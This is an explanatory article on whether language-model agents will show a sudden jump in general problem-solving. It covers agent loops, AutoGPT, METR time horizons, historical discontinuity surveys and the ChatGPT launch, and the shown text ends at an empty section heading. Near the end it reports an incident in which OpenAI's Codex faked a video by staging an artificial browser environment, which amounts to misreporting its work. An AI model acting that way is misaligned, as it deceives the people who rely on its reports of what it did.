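# Will language-model agents bring a sudden jump in general problem-solving ability?

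## Language models, agents and the claim of a sudden jump

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, are language models that developers have adapted to answer a user's messages. An agent is software that runs such a model in a loop. The model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the task ends. Companies now sell agents that write software, operate a web browser or research a question for several minutes before delivering a report.

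Since 2023 people have disagreed about how language-model agents will improve at general problem-solving, meaning success across many kinds of unfamiliar task rather than at one skill such as programming. Some expect agents to become good at it suddenly and with little warning, much as capable chatbots seemed to appear overnight in 2022. Others reply that language models learn to predict likely text, so their problem-solving ability depends on the text they learn from and should grow only as that text does.

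### How developers make a language model

Software first cuts text into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and replaces each with a number. The model takes the sequence of numbers and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, producing even an essay or a computer program one token at a time.

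The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Developers have the network predict each next token in a very large body of text, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, which is not always what a user wants. It may follow a question with five more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions. In Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes pretraining as a form of imitation, since the model learns to reproduce what people wrote.

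Fine-tuning means training a base model further on a narrower goal. Developers make a chatbot by fine-tuning on conversations in which someone gives an instruction and receives a useful reply.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model produces an attempt, a scoring rule assigns it a reward, and training makes outputs that earn reward more likely. For chatbots, human raters usually compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the reward. Since 2024, developers have put much more computing power into training on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, models trained this way start to split problems into intermediate steps and go back over their work, which looks to people like reasoning.

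### One pass through the agent loop

"Agent" has no generally accepted definition. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent when it pursues more complex goals in more complex surroundings, plans and adapts without help, and acts directly instead of advising a person.

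A language model becomes an agent through scaffolding, the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory and tools. Engineers also call this software a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

The loop is simple, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of it for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In an invented example, an online shop has a function that should take 10% off a price. When a test runs the function on a price of 100, it returns 110 instead of 90, so the test fails. The programmer asks the agent to fix the function.

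The scaffolding first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a description of each available tool (one of them runs commands on the programmer's computer), the name of the folder that holds the code, and the goal, which is to make the failing test pass. The model then generates a short plan to run the test, find the fault, correct it and test again. It also generates a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and the command to give it. Here the command runs the test. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffolding recognises the format, executes the command and appends the output, "expected 90, got 110", to the prompt, which completes one pass.

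On the next pass the model receives everything so far, including the error message, and generates a call that opens the file containing the discount function. The file has a plus sign where a minus sign belongs. A third call edits the line, and a fourth reruns the test, which now passes. The model then generates a message to the programmer, and because the message contains no tool call, the loop ends. On every pass the model has just extended a text, but that text now includes facts from the programmer's machine.

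Real jobs take longer, and Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. Each call lengthens the prompt, but every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. When the record grows too long, the scaffolding replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, in March 2023. Within three weeks, two independent developers had each published a program that ran it in a loop. AutoGPT came out on 30 March and BabyAGI on 2 April. A user typed in a goal, such as a meal plan for the week, and the program prompted GPT-4 to write a to-do list and then work through the items one by one. AutoGPT could also browse the web and store notes outside the model. Both developers used GPT-4 as any paying customer could, without training or modifying a model.

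AutoGPT topped the trending lists on Twitter and GitHub, a code-sharing site, for two weeks. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 essay in the newsletter Latent Space, presented autonomous agents as the next "killer app" after ChatGPT. The magazine Fortune (2023) said BabyAGI could plan and run a campaign to win Twitter followers, or create and run a content-marketing business.

In practice, the programs did much less. GPT-4 usually produced a sensible list of tasks and sometimes completed a few of them before getting off track. One early reviewer watched BabyAGI repeatedly rewrite its first task without moving on to the second. Lee, in Understanding AI, suspects that small errors compounded. A model trained to imitate finished documents has little practice recovering from its own mistakes, so one mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where another is more likely. Most people had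 given up on both programs by the end of 2023.

In November 2023, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues published *GAIA*, a test of 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious, such as looking up how many patients a particular acne trial enrolled according to a government website. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions may need any number. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15% correctly when a person chose its tools. AutoGPT let GPT-4 choose tools by itself. The team, which included someone from the AutoGPT project, called its results on the first two levels disappointing and said the way AutoGPT prompted the model might be at fault.

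*Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent framework, lists AutoGPT at 15% on Level 1, under 1% on Level 2 and zero on Level 3. GPT-4 without the loop scored about 10%, 2% and zero. Averaged over the three levels, that is 5% with the loop and 4% without. The underlying system's ability had barely changed, even though public attention to agents had jumped within a fortnight.

Toner and colleagues write that the early agents were too error-prone to be useful, but showed that the gap between generating text and taking actions might be much smaller than people had assumed. Closing that gap took time. At the May 2024 workshop behind their report, participants asked an agent to reserve a certain book at a certain library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

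Working agents began to appear in the second half of 2024. Early that year, the software company StackBlitz had tried to build a product that creates an app from a single prompt, but found the models' code too inaccurate. Its chief executive says a new generation of models in the middle of the year made the product, Bolt.new, possible. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that by October 2025 an agent had answered 65% of GAIA's 165 public questions.

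### The time horizon

Researchers mostly compare agents across years by their time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that an agent completes with a probability of one half. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))), where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish faster than people do. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning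 and cybersecurity, and the human times reflect a competent newcomer to the code, not someone who knows it well. An agent's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

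### The two arguments

The argument for a sudden jump runs by analogy with chatbots.

1. Chatbots became capable abruptly. In 2022 a program that could converse usefully on almost any subject seemed to arrive all at once.
2. Agents add planning and tools to the same kind of model that runs a chatbot.
3. So agents may do for problem-solving what chatbots did for conversation, and become good at most of it within a short time.

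The second premise implies that most of the work is already done. Toner and colleagues list the features that attract developers to language models as a base for agents: broad knowledge of the world, the ability to follow plain-language instructions and form plans, and some skill with computer tools such as email and a browser. Earlier AI systems had these features only in narrow areas, if at all. If a model already has them across many subjects but lacks a reliable way to string actions together, then supplying it could improve the model's performance on all those subjects at once.

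The argument against starts from how developers make the models.

1. Developers fit language models to predict text.
2. A model's problem-solving therefore depends on what that text contains, and should grow only as the text does.
3. A loop with tools adds nothing to what the model has learned. So no general jump should follow from wrapping a model in one.

On this view, AutoGPT's performance was predictable, because the loop gave GPT-4 more chances to make mistakes without giving it any new skill at avoiding them. Progress would come field by field, as developers gather or produce suitable material for each, and an agent that excels at programming could remain poor at running a business. Both sides can agree that agents will keep improving, but they disagree about how quickly and whether it will happen in every field at once.

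### Agents in late 2026

Agents now do work that was far out of reach for AutoGPT. Early in the year Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code for the machine to run). These jobs would take a person weeks or months, though the agents had unusually exact specifications. In September OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" (*Research acceleration*, 2026), a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the company's own figures from November, its agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents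 ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the best models can do tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks agents can reliably finish in those companies' everyday research are many times shorter than benchmark results suggest.

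## What counts as a sudden jump, and how often technologies have had one

The research group AI Impacts studies the history of technology for clues about AI. Its paper *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a sudden jump, or discontinuity, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from earlier progress. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do.) The size of the jump is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain.

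The article's example is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against each other, and in 2007 its top rating rose by as much as it would have in a little over five years at the earlier rate. A later page, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, put the jump at four years and dated it to 2008. Part of the jump came from faster computers, because the association moved some programs to new hardware at about the time that a strong new program took the lead. Ratings on lists that kept their old hardware rose by roughly 120 points less.

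AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years since the last data point. If a quantity was 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts records only jumps of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, rather than from a best guess based on a few scattered points.

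### A worked example with time horizons

Suppose the longest time horizon of any agent has doubled every seven months, the pace METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, and a new release raises it from 1 hour to 32 hours. That is five doublings, or 35 months of progress. If the previous record-holder came out four months earlier, the discontinuity is 31 months. For a doubling time T, old horizon h₀, new horizon h₁ and gap g between the two releases, the discontinuity is T × log₂(h₁/h₀) − g.

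The size of the jump depends on the assumed trend. With a doubling time of four months, the same release represents 20 months of progress and a discontinuity of 16 months. So if growth has sped up lately, fitting the trend to recent models alone will give smaller jumps than fitting it to models since 2019.

The choice of scale matters far more. Suppose the horizon had grown from half an hour to an hour over the previous seven months, and a forecaster expected it to keep gaining half an hour every seven months. The extra 31 hours would then take 62 steps, or about 36 years. But the horizon has doubled steadily for six years, so a straight line describes it poorly and 31 months is the better answer. The right scale is harder to settle in other cases. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it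 about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fits the warship data better.

Measurement error can also look like a jump. Even after METR improved its tests, the upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the best estimate. That difference is more than one doubling, or over eight months of apparent progress.

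### Fast growth, acceleration and surprise

A horizon that doubles every seven months more than triples each year, but if every release falls on the trend line, there is no discontinuity.

Acceleration is a change in the slope of the trend. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth times distance, doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the same data. Acceleration and a jump can be hard to tell apart in practice. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgment about research experiments, fitted separate lines to its main score before and after each model release and found a break in the trend at GPT-5.2. Two such lines can differ in height as well as slope, so the break alone does not show whether the trend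 sped up or jumped.

How surprising progress seems depends on who is watching. Cotra, who works at METR and knows its data well, made forecasts for 2026 and reported about a month later that those on software engineering already felt much too conservative. Someone who never looks at the data may be surprised even by steady growth. A commenter on Nuño Sempere's essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* thinks this makes studying discontinuities close to useless, since European ships may have improved gradually, but that didn't help the Aztecs. The objection is fair if the question is how much warning society will get, but it doesn't affect whether the agents' ability will jump suddenly, which people can check by measuring it.

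### What the historical surveys found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. AI Impacts chose them from about ninety suggestions it had collected, and from others, based on how likely a jump seemed and whether data existed. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred years. For many of these jumps, the earlier data were sparse or noisy. Only 12 trends (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of those jumps.

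| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (First World War) | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | About 350 |
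| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had a large robust jump about once every thousand years, and such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress.

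Some of the ten events happened more because someone decided to build something than because it had just become possible. Grace suggests that the German army could have fired shells 25 miles into the air earlier than it did, but had no use for such an inaccurate gun until it wanted to frighten people in Paris. Jumps were also more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Broader measures were smoother. For example, nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but did not clearly give more explosive power for the money.

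The 1919 flight is the most instructive case for agents. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean, so its speed did not count towards the Atlantic record. Aircraft improved in both speed and range over the next sixteen years, and when they could finally cross the Atlantic, the record rose about fourfold at once. Anyone who had followed their progress could have predicted the jump. Agents could show the same pattern if a shortcoming such as unreliability keeps skills they already have from counting towards their measured ability.

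Jumps often mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Korzekwa says the first version of a new technology is almost always poor. The first transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing, and the first transatlantic cable failed within weeks. AutoGPT fits this description well. Korzekwa expects rapid improvement after a poor first version, but gives about even odds that at least one of the patterns he describes is mostly wrong.

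To avoid the bias of looking for jumps, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and used his own judgment to conclude that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, and so estimated roughly a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump, and about a 0.1% chance in any one year. For AI he raised the figures to 30% overall and, if a jump does come, 2% a year, but said he had no principled method for this adjustment.

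We can roughly check the two studies against each other because AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the fifty technologies. Sempere had marked seven of those eight as plausibly having a big jump, but AI Impacts had found a big jump in only three. Reading about a technology apparently often makes its progress seem more sudden than measurements show.

### Whether AI belongs with these cases

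Both surveys suggest that large jumps are unusual, but they are a weak guide to jumps of the size that matters for agents. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years' progress. At seven months per doubling, ten years is about 17 doublings, which would take an agent from a one-hour horizon to roughly 145,000 hours, or about 70 years of full-time work. A jump from one hour to a 40-hour week would change what agents are good for, yet it equals only about three years of progress. The fourfold gain of 1919 counted as 350 years because ships had improved so slowly, whereas agents on trend gain as much in 14 months. Neither survey measured how often technologies jump ahead by two or three years.

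The surveys also include few AI cases. AI Impacts examined two trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years. Sempere thought GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. It had about ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as the largest earlier model, which was only four months old. Commenters replied that its accuracy at predicting text seemed to follow the existing trend, so any jump was only in the resources used.

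AI Impacts also reviewed eleven arguments that AGI is a special case. It found none of them convincing but considers the question open.

Two arguments for a sudden jump come from biology. Humans achieve far more than other apes after a short period of separate evolution. They also have larger brains, so a modest increase in computing power might bring a large increase in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for skill at physics or engineering, so it may have missed gains that developers aiming for those skills would make step by step. Humans may also owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. And if extra hardware improved ability that much, developers would already be using a lot of it.

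Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may rest on one simple idea, and whoever finds it will leap ahead. But people have discovered many simple and valuable things, and few of them caused a jump. If today's methods already contain the idea, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which usually happens gradually.

The feedback argument, that each improvement speeds up the next once AI can do AI research, has strengthened the most since 2018. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and rarely lead to runaway growth, but said it would reconsider if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers a quantitative model fitted to data on recent AI progress. In 49% of its simulations, progress accelerated without extra computing power or human labour. The largest source of uncertainty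 was how quickly AI systems are becoming cheaper to run for a given research output. That is a substantial chance of acceleration, but the acceleration would start gradually, with each step only slightly larger than the last.

Another argument for a sudden jump is that after the enormous effort of developing one AGI, a company could run a vast number of copies almost at once. AI Impacts thinks this rests on a confusion, since the same is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines in a day, but the player it replaces on each machine was only slightly worse. Copying can suddenly increase how widely a technology is used, and it can magnify a jump in ability, but it does not create a jump in ability.

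Several arguments for a sudden jump rely on thresholds. A boat that improves steadily will at some point be able to reach the next island, and an AI slightly better than a human worker might be worth far more than one slightly worse. AI Impacts replies that if crossing a threshold pays a hundred times more, manufacturers will spend nearly a hundred times more to cross it early, so value for money need not jump even when technical performance does. It adds that people differ in skill and jobs differ in difficulty, so machines overtake humans at many separate points. Another argument is that a machine fit to replace a person must be adequate at everything, and will by then be far better at some things. The reply is that people can use the machine for those things earlier, as drivers already use computers for navigation. This reply fits agents well, because programmers used them under supervision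 long before the agents could finish large jobs alone. The reply about spending is weaker, because developers can only spend more to reach a threshold early if they know where it is.

The last two arguments add little. The first example of any technology is a jump from zero, but if that jump mattered much, a broader measure that people already tracked would jump too. AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games with one method, may have been a discontinuity, but AI Impacts had not investigated it.

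### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain why Google DeepMind expects "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. They don't predict smooth growth over calendar time. If AI takes over AI research, research effort could multiply within months, and ability could rise fast enough to look like a jump while still growing in line with its inputs. The company's safety plan relies on continuity because it involves testing safeguards on each generation of models before a much stronger one exists.

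They first argue that large jumps are rare in fields where many people work hard towards the same goal. Such work splits into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can stand in for each other, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and luck on any one averages out. They cite AI Impacts as evidence, so this part of their case has the same limits as the survey. They accept that this argument might not hold after a fundamental change in how people build AI.

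Broad test scores, which are more direct evidence, have been fairly predictable. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power used to train the model. Owen (2024) extrapolated combined scores over a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. An error that large would hide a sizeable jump, so the second result is only weak evidence that scores are predictable.

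Performance on single tasks is less regular, and on some of them smaller models score near chance while larger ones score well above it. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which accuracy rose from chance to more than 90%. The two they describe, a set of arithmetic word problems and a task chosen to trip up language models, each involved an increase in computing power of roughly ten times or more. The rise might have looked gradual if models of intermediate size had been tested.

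Finally, they consider specific proposals for how a future jump might happen and judge them unlikely. The proposal they take most seriously is that a model might gain many new abilities "all at once" when it reaches some level of coherent reasoning. They answer that other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely jump. The 1919 flight shows that such technologies do sometimes jump.

They also caution that most studies of smooth improvement keep the scaffolding fixed and vary only the size of the model. Better scaffolding or further training might produce larger jumps. If someone outside the company that made a model found such a technique, and it worked on models already in public use, many users would gain the new ability at once, before anyone had tested it for safety. There is therefore good evidence that models improve smoothly as they get larger, when they are trained and tested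 in the same way, but less evidence that the changes that turn a model into an agent bring smooth improvement.

### One skill and general ability

Google DeepMind's plan can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Generality matters most for the claim about agents. Models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, even as overall performance rose steadily (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). On a test that weights 50 skills equally, a model that goes from 0% to 100% on one skill raises its total score by two percentage points.

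A sudden jump in one skill has even less effect on real jobs, because they need several skills together. An agent that suddenly writes flawless code still cannot run a shop if it misjudges suppliers. A model can also be good at one skill and bad at another that seems similar. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts an experiment with 758 consultants in which those using a model did much better on tasks within its ability and worse on a similarly difficult task outside it.

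To detect a general jump, researchers need a measure that combines many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of ability. The best models have gained 0.55 units a year on it, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A release 1.65 units above the previous best would therefore represent three years of progress, from which researchers would subtract the time between the two releases to find the size of the jump. The trend may already have changed, since every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering.

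A jump could still be general if many skills depend on the same thing. Ruan and colleagues (2024), whom Shah and colleagues cite as evidence of continuity, found that three underlying factors account for most of the differences between models on eight standard tests, and that the main one grows smoothly with computing power. This smooth growth supports gradual progress, but if one factor lies behind so many scores, a training method or scaffold that suddenly improved it would raise them all together.

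## The arrival of chatbots in 2022: what changed suddenly and what did not

The analogy between agents and chatbots rests on how people remember the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022, and by 5 December it had more than a million registered users, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). But the model behind it had finished training early that year, and software developers had been using closely related models for months.

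### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters whose main novelty was its size. Like any base model, it needed a prompt that made the desired answer a likely continuation. OpenAI offered it through an API, which lets a developer's program send requests to the model, and did not market it to the public.

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI announced that InstructGPT had become the default model on its API. Contractors had written examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI had used both to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But InstructGPT did only about as well as GPT-3 on academic language tests. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI wrote that the method "unlocks"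 abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, so it could teach the model little new.

ChatGPT applied the same recipe to a model from the newer GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI (2022) said the main difference was in the data, which now included conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. This made the model better at dialogue. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. Anyone could try ChatGPT free on a web page. OpenAI gave developers another GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, in the same week (VentureBeat, 2022), but few people outside the software business have heard of it.

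The people who built ChatGPT did not think they had made a breakthrough. Will Douglas Heaven interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that standard tests showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and earlier models, but that ChatGPT was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available through its API for almost a year. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but a much smaller one, and Leike said the team did not understand why it had spread so fast.

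Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar account years later in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Before the launch, OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test the chatbot. GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and GPT-3.5 looked so poor next to it that Brockman could not imagine people wanting GPT-3.5. He saw ChatGPT mainly as a way to get the company's servers ready for GPT-4, the model he expected to change the world. The servers had trouble within days of the launch, and even the login system became a bottleneck.

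GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Its skill at exams came mostly from pretraining. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model did as well on multiple-choice exams as the version OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback.

### Ability, use and attention

Test scores rose both before and after ChatGPT, but ChatGPT itself did little to raise them. One widely used test, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and guessing gives a score of about 25%. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, GPT-3 scored 44% when the test came out in September 2020. The best model had reached 68% by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

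By the method for measuring discontinuities, GPT-4 was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. A straight line through the first two scores rises by about 1.1 percentage points a month, so GPT-4's gain of 18 points represents about 16 months of progress, and it arrived nine months after the June 2022 score. The discontinuity grows to about 14 months if we count only to August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. The trend rests on only two points, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several months. GPT-4 is still the best candidate for a jump in ability, and the public could not use it until more than three months after ChatGPT had made chatbots famous.

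GPT-4's best-known result makes its improvement over GPT-3.5 look larger than it was. On the US bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, which OpenAI placed near the 10th percentile of test-takers, and GPT-4 scored 298, near the 90th. Those figures imply that about 80% of human candidates score within the 85 points between the two models, so a model that improves steadily will overtake most of them in a short time. The 90th-percentile figure is also doubtful. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez (2023) that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had already found GPT-3.5 well above chance on the multiple-choice part, though short of a pass. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school pupils, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5, with 30 out of 150 against 36.

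The number of users jumped. ChatGPT had 100 million users by some estimates in January 2023, two months after its launch, as Heaven reported in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI's records to count weekly users, a stricter measure, and found over 100 million after one year, almost 350 million after two and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. Use grew quickly after the first months, but without another such jump. The earliest users sent somewhat fewer messages during 2023, and their use began to grow again only in late 2024. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the later growth partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering new uses for abilities the models already had.

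Public attention is harder to measure, but it grew at least as fast. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling with screenshots in the first days, and journalists called ChatGPT "breathtaking" and "dazzling". Within about three months, Microsoft had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI and added a chatbot to its search engine. ChatGPT also surprised many machine-learning researchers, as did GPT-4's programming and reasoning skills.

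### How far the analogy carries over to agents

Use of chatbots and attention to them therefore rose abruptly in 2022, but their ability, as measured by tests, mostly did not. If agents followed the same pattern, millions of people would start using them within weeks. That would be a large event for society, but not a jump in problem-solving ability, because researchers would already have measured what the agents could do.

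Tests do not fully measure how well a model does what people want, however. Leike told Heaven that although ChatGPT was not a fundamentally more capable model, getting it to do what people want was "amazing progress". The best evidence for this view is InstructGPT. Contractors judged that a small amount of training on human feedback improved a model's answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did. If ability means how well a system responds to a plain request, then ability jumped with InstructGPT. But that jump reached developers at least ten months before ChatGPT, and the public did not notice. OpenAI had already kept InstructGPT models in a trial version on its API for over a year before January 2022.

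No single change produced the success of 2022. Liam Fedus, another of the people Heaven interviewed, pointed out that many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had failed, so a chat window needed a good model behind it. The quiet year on the API showed that a good model was not enough either. The last step to ChatGPT was small because the earlier steps had been large. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* counts five years from the transformer, the network design behind these models, to ChatGPT, and says developers spent most of that time scaling up.

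For agents to follow the same course, models would need unused skill at long tasks, as GPT-3 had unused skill at answering questions. People could tell that GPT-3 had this skill because careful prompts already produced good answers. AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a simple loop, was a similar test for agents. Attention to it jumped and its use rose and fell, but the loop barely improved GPT-4's results, which suggests that GPT-4 had little unused skill at long tasks that a simple loop could bring out. This was evidence about one model and one crude program, and later models could have more unused skill.

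A chatbot's mistakes also do less harm than an agent's. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, that slightly rewording a question could determine whether it was able to answer, and that it usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking for clarification. Leike said a few months later that it "fails a lot". It spread anyway, because a person reads each reply, ignores the bad ones and asks again. An agent acts on its own output. If it gets 95% of steps right and cannot repair a mistake, it will finish a twenty-step job only about 36% of the time, so it may be useless at an error rate that would still make a chatbot a good product.

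Errors in agent work can also be harder to see than a bad poem from a chatbot, which most people would spot in seconds. Dan Luu, an expert programmer, describes one in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Luu had OpenAI's agent Codex reproduce a software fault, and it delivered a convincing video that appeared to show a feature working before a certain code change and failing after it. Luu felt that something was off, repeated the test by hand, and found that the agent had faked the video by building an artificial browser environment to stage the fault.

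This difference in how much harm errors do helps to explain why agents took hold first in programming, where software can do much of the checking. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used an agent to speed up a piece of the company's software that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years. The agent tried small changes in about 120 automated experiments, while 974 existing tests checked that nothing had broken, and it made the software 53% faster on its benchmarks. Simon Willison, in posts tagged "november-2025-inflection", credits such test suites with much of the success of coding agents. Lütke could discard a failed experiment with almost no harm, much as a chatbot's user can ignore a bad reply, but an agent that negotiates a contract has no such tests to run.

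### Coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

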